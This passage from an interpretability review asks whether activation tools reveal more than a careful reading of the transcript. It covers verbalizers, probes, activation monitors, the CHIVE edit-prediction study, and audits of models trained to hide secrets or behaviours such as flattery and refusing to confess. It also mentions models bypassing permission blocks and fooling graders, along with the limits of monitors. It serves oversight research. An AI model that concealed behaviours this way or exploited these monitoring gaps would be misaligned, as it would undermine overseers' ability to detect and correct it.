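Even a correct self-report may not come from the state it describes. Suppose the model that said Teodor Brankwell was born in Leeds is asked whether it recalled this, and it replies that it made the answer up. The reply is true, but the model could have inferred it by rereading the conversation and finding that it associates nothing with the name. Another model could draw the same conclusion from the same transcript.

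To find out which happened, researchers would have to change the activations while keeping the words the same. They could strengthen the features for a familiar name while the model processes "Brankwell", supply "Leeds" as the answer, stop the intervention, and then ask the model whether it had recalled the birthplace. A second copy would get the same transcript with no intervention. If only the first copy said it had recalled the answer, its report would be false but would depend on its earlier activations. If both copies said they had made the answer up, the model would probably be inferring this from the text, as a careful reader could.

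## Do activations tell more than a careful reading of the transcript?

Many of the scores in earlier sections compare a probe with guessing, output probabilities or the model's own verdict, so they can't show whether a careful reader of the transcript would have done as well. Several research groups have compared a model's activations with a strong reader of the text, or with another model's activations for the same text, and most found a small advantage or none for the model's own activations. Activation tools have helped more in audits of models that researchers had trained to hide something, although text-only methods have often done even better in those audits.

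### Questions that a verbalizer can answer without activations

A verbalizer has knowledge stored in its own weights, so a correct answer about an activation may have come from either the verbalizer or the target model. Li and colleagues tried to find out which, using two methods and open models with 8 billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts one activation from the target model into a copy of that model while the copy completes a sentence such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token at one layer.

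Earlier researchers had tested both methods on questions about something in the target's prompt, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same model received the prompt and the question as ordinary text, without any activations. These are the average shares of right answers over six kinds of question:

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
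| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only scores may even be too low, because an answer counted as correct only if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens, and models without LIT's training tend to give longer replies.

A verbalizer can name the dollar from the words "United States" alone if its own weights store that fact. Li and colleagues' reconstruction experiment, described earlier, showed that such words can be recovered from activations. A verbalizer can therefore score well on these questions without using any information about what the target model has stored.

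A fairer test needs facts that the target knows and the verbalizer doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each of them a home country and five favourite things, such as a food and a sport, and trained the target on biographies and interviews about them. In one version, the attributes fitted the associations of each person's name. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In a third, the people and their attributes were entirely fictional. These are the shares of right answers when Llama 3 had to name a person's country:

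| Attributes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the name | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Entirely fictional | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's score collapsed when the target was trained on shuffled attributes. The score would have changed little if LIT had been reporting what the target had learned. When given this target's activations, the verbalizer produced answers that matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. For example, it would still tend to answer "Japan" for someone with a Japanese name after the target had learned "Brazil".

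In the reverse test, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on fictional people and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on them. LIT still named the right value in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the target had never been trained on those values, so even the lucky guesses came from the verbalizer.

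These results discredit the older benchmarks more than the idea of reading activations. A verbalizer is unlikely to output a country name that wasn't in its training data, so a score of zero for fictional countries doesn't show that the activations lacked the information. Li and colleagues also tested only small models and didn't test the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Anthropic now uses.

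### Can another model's activations do as well?

A linear probe adds no knowledge of the world, so it avoids this problem. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes in *Masked by Consensus* to test whether a model's activations contain information about its own success that another model's activations lack. They studied Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

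To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations at the last token of the question and others on Qwen's and Gemma's activations for the same question. If Llama's activations contained information about its accuracy that the other models' activations lacked, the probe trained on Llama should have done best.

On the full test sets, probes trained on a model's own activations usually predicted its success no better than probes trained on other models' activations. The two kinds of probe matched each other on mathematics. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe had a clear lead, of about 0.02 in AUROC. Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so Gemma may simply represent questions more usefully than they do.

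Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models obscured a difference. Any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's activations may detect whether Gemma will succeed, which usually predicts whether Llama will too.

Suppose Llama and Gemma agree on 80 out of 100 questions and disagree on the other 20. A probe on Llama's activations correctly predicts whether Llama succeeds for 64 of the 80 and 11 of the 20, while a probe on Gemma's activations does so for 65 and 10. Both probes get 75 predictions right in total, but the Llama probe does better on the questions where the models disagree.

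The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could then have predicted the other model's success and reversed that prediction. On factual questions, each model's own probe now had a statistically significant lead on all three datasets, but it still had no lead on mathematics.

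The factual lead was about 5%, but this isn't five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

share closed = (own probe − best outside probe) / (1 − best outside probe)

In a version of the experiment that also included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe by 0.034 AUROC on one set of quiz questions, or 6.8% of the distance from the outside probe's score to a perfect one. These figures imply an AUROC, averaged over layers, of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's, both close to guessing. At the best layer the lead was 0.081, but Gemma's probe still reached only about 0.56.

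Part of the lead may also come from how the test treats the outside probes. On questions where two models disagree, one succeeds exactly when the other fails, so anything a probe has learned about Gemma's success makes it worse at predicting Llama's. But this handicap exists only if Gemma's activations contain something specific to Gemma, so the result still suggests that models have some information specific to themselves.

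Ashuach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and factual questions differ because the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mainly on its structure, which any model can read, whereas a model's ability to answer a factual question depends more on what that model has stored. The lead on factual questions was near zero in early layers and became reliable at around layers 10 to 15, roughly where one would expect it if it came from retrieving stored facts. When the researchers reduced the questions to their names and nouns, much of the probes' success on factual questions remained, so familiarity with the subject probably accounts for a lot of it.

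Neither kind of probe was given the model's answer. Someone reading the transcript would see the answer and might know it was wrong, so probes on the model's own activations may not outperform a good reader even if they outperform probes on other models' activations.

### The original run and a later replay

Oldfield and colleagues gave their monitors both the prompt and the answer. In their forum experiment, described earlier, each monitor had to predict whether a hint had changed the model's verdict. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the exchange ended, so it could read the exchange's activations at every layer of the model without changing them.

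The researchers tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the answer. They prepared three altered versions of each exchange, ran the model on them, and trained a separate monitor on each version. The first version paraphrased the user's message. The second kept the wording but put the whole exchange into a single message, with tags showing who wrote what. The third kept the wording and format but added a note at the start saying that the exchange was a replay. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run.

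They also ran a second experiment in which the model decided whether to accept a proposed change to some code. The information it retrieved included a planted note claiming that a human reviewer had approved the change. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have rejected the change without the note. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-14B:

| Source of the prediction | Forum verdicts | Code review |
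|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the original run | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Monitor on the replay with a note | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Monitor on the reformatted exchange | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Monitor on the paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between the answers' log-probabilities | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The original run had only a slight advantage over a replay of the same words. Across four models, its lead over the best altered version on forum verdicts was at most 0.014. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, its lead over the two versions that kept the original wording could be due to chance.

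Paraphrasing lowered performance much more, probably because the effect of a hint can depend on the exact wording of the anecdote. Rewording changed whether the hint mattered in 13% to 17% of the forum test cases, depending on the model. Every method did worse on these cases, but the monitors trained on original runs still had the highest average AUROC in all four models, often by a wider margin than on the other cases. So the original activations seem most useful when the outcome depends on fine details of the prompt.

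In another test, the monitor read an exchange that contained no hint and predicted whether adding one would change the model's answer. Monitors trained on the original activations again did best.

The earlier experiment with injected vectors showed that such monitors can use information found only in the activations, so an inability to use it doesn't explain why their leads are small. Oldfield and colleagues don't know what causes the remaining lead.

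The experiment shows that someone who has the exact transcript and a copy of the model can recover nearly all of the useful signal later. It doesn't compare activations with text, because all of these monitors read activations from the model they were monitoring. Someone who has only the transcript of a commercial model can't recompute the model's activations. To find out how well that person could do from the text alone, researchers would have to train a different model on the same labelled transcripts, which Oldfield and colleagues didn't do.

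### Predicting what an edit will change

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with a strong reader. They built CHIVE, a system that searches for odd behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find out what causes it.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). It claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the actual range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which shows that the misleading names had caused the error.

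The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and the claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also call one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, up to five times. It couldn't edit the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

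The researchers then repeated the test with two other companies' models as readers. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Reader | Transcript only | With an activation oracle | With an NLA | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

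No tool improved any reader's score, and two of them made Gemini's score much worse. The result was the same when the researchers used Qwen3-8B as the target, allowed more or fewer calls, or had another Claude model improve each tool's instructions overnight. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which helped develop two of the three tools, so they had little reason to look for a negative result.

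### Why the tools didn't help

The readers did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

In one case where the NLA's descriptions helped, Gemma was advising on how to build a chatbot and had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language, which might have led Gemma to notice the problem. But the descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't. Opus therefore lowered its estimate of the probability that the edit would matter from 0.50 to 0.25, and the edit did not matter.

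In another case, Gemma looked up a video streamer called "xqc" although the user hadn't named anyone. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Opus identified this from the transcript alone and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would change the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions of the name mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading these descriptions, Opus wrongly lowered its estimate to 0.32.

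Karvonen and colleagues found a general reason for such failures. The tools usually picked up both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but they almost never connected the two. The NLA descriptions that Opus read explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. They contained vaguer supporting clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues had some predictive value alone, with an AUROC of 0.60, but they mostly repeated what the reader could already see in the transcript, and adding them to the reader's prediction improved it by just 0.001.

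The connection may be missing from the activations, or the tools may fail to extract it. The result therefore applies to three current tools and doesn't set a limit on what activations contain. Some edits may also have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

The researchers also looked for privileged information without using a tool. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict this for the other. Each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. Li, Guo and colleagues had found that the same two models predicted their own behaviour better than each other's in the narrower setting of planted hints, so any such advantage may depend heavily on the task.

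### Would a reader have thought of it anyway?

Some researchers value activation tools mainly as a source of ideas they can check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four cases from the NLA study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the replies in the wrong language and the planned rhymes. They described each behaviour, without giving its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data ended before the NLA study, and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the explanation the NLA had suggested was among the first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

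The language switch was one of the harder cases for Opus 4.5, which ranked faulty training data first in 3 of 10 attempts and in the top three in 6. Someone debugging the model would probably have considered that explanation without an NLA, although the NLA could have given them a reason to check it first. The test may also have been a little too easy, because the people who described the behaviours already knew the causes and could have hinted at them without meaning to.

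An NLA might be more valuable for finding behaviour that nobody has noticed. A developer could run it on many thousands of transcripts and look for unusual descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues accept this use, but their experiment doesn't test it, because CHIVE had already identified the behaviour and the reader only had to explain it.

### What this means for system cards

In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues discuss how far their result applies to Anthropic's system cards, which use similar tools. Much of the behaviour CHIVE found was simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model may represent more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, in a form the tools can detect more easily. System cards also focus on cases where a tool gave a surprisingly specific result, and these may be more informative than the average case in the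 experiment.

System cards also differ in that they often describe what a model believed rather than what caused it to act. But the belief usually matters because of what it implies about the cause. If a tool suggests that a model regarded bypassing a permissions block as legitimate, readers will find this reassuring only if they think the model would otherwise have stopped. The CHIVE results give little reason to trust that inference without an intervention. Researchers also often take these readings after the model has acted, when a representation of past deception could look like an intention to deceive.

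Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on activation tools are only suggestive. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with a reader who had only the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tools added.

### Audits of models with something to hide

In an audit experiment, researchers train a model to have a secret or a hidden trait and then measure how often an investigator discovers it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* presents three such cases. Two involve models described earlier, one playing Taboo and one hiding the user's gender. In the third, a model follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and won't reveal the instruction. The investigator, a small language model, tries to guess each secret with help from different tools.

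Reading the activations with the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder consistently raised the success rate above simple baselines, but methods that used only text did best in all three cases. The most effective method was prefilling, in which the researchers began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well, perhaps because its secrecy training applied mainly to its role as the assistant.

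*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. The models were also trained not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the investigator and could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

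With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tools used only text. Another language model wrote many different openings for the hidden model to continue. The investigator's success rate was 58.0% when the openings were raw text, 53.2% when they were the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when they were the start of the assistant's reply. Without the other model's varied openings, the same methods did no better than chat.

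The results for activation tools depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden models. Some had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations that showed it. For models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. A text method reached 86.6% on the same models. For models trained on conversations, the activation tools left the success rate at about 34%. Tools that helped with the easier models often made the investigator less successful on models trained more strongly against confessing.

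Activation oracles were among the better activation tools, beating chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools gave informative results when tested separately but didn't help the investigator. The investigator sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate useful results from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a guess. A better investigator might therefore get more from the same activations.

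Of these results, the NLA audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier favours activations most. The NLA raised the investigator's success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%, which is still low. The rate without the NLA is the nearest equivalent to a text-only score.

All three audits compare activations with text methods that go beyond a careful reading of one conversation. The strongest of these methods, prefilling a reply and completing raw text, require rerunning the model on altered prompts, with control over its input that many users of commercial services don't have. An investigator who can only chat with the model is closer to an ordinary reader, and activation tools sometimes helped compared with chat alone.

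### Why the two groups of results differ

Karvonen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to whether the important information is already in the prompt. Narrow training on a secret can make the secret appear in a model's activations when nothing in the text explains it. If the word "moon" is active just as a Taboo model starts its reply, and nobody has mentioned the moon, an investigator has a strong clue even without knowing how the model uses the word. In the randomNum case, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so the reader learned nothing new from finding them in the activations. It was still unclear whether they had caused the mistake.

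The tasks also require different kinds of answers. A list of words or a short description can name a secret word, the user's gender or a trait such as flattery, but CHIVE requires a judgement about cause and effect, which current tools rarely produce.

Training on a small, narrow set of examples can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so audits of models trained this way could overstate how well activation tools work. To reduce this effect, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge* mixed the examples for its Taboo and gender models with at least ten times as many unrelated ones. The gap in AuditBench between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations suggests that the training method still matters a great deal.

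The length of the transcript matters too. In the experiments on lying, a probe beat a strong judge on Llama 3.3 70B, whose short answers gave the judge little evidence. CHIVE's readers had the full prompt and a longer reply, where the cause of the behaviour was often visible.

Activations seem most likely to help detect made-up answers when the question is about an obscure but real person, whose birthplace one model has stored and another hasn't. Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for activations on this sort of question, but they didn't compare their probes with a reader who had seen the answer.

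It is hard to say which group of results is the better guide to hidden problems in commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language because of specific faulty examples in its training data, so that case somewhat resembles a planted secret. A general tendency to agree with users, learned from many kinds of feedback, may leave no single out-of-place word for a tool to find. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods because audit results can depend on them, but all their models learned the hidden behaviour through a short period of additional training.
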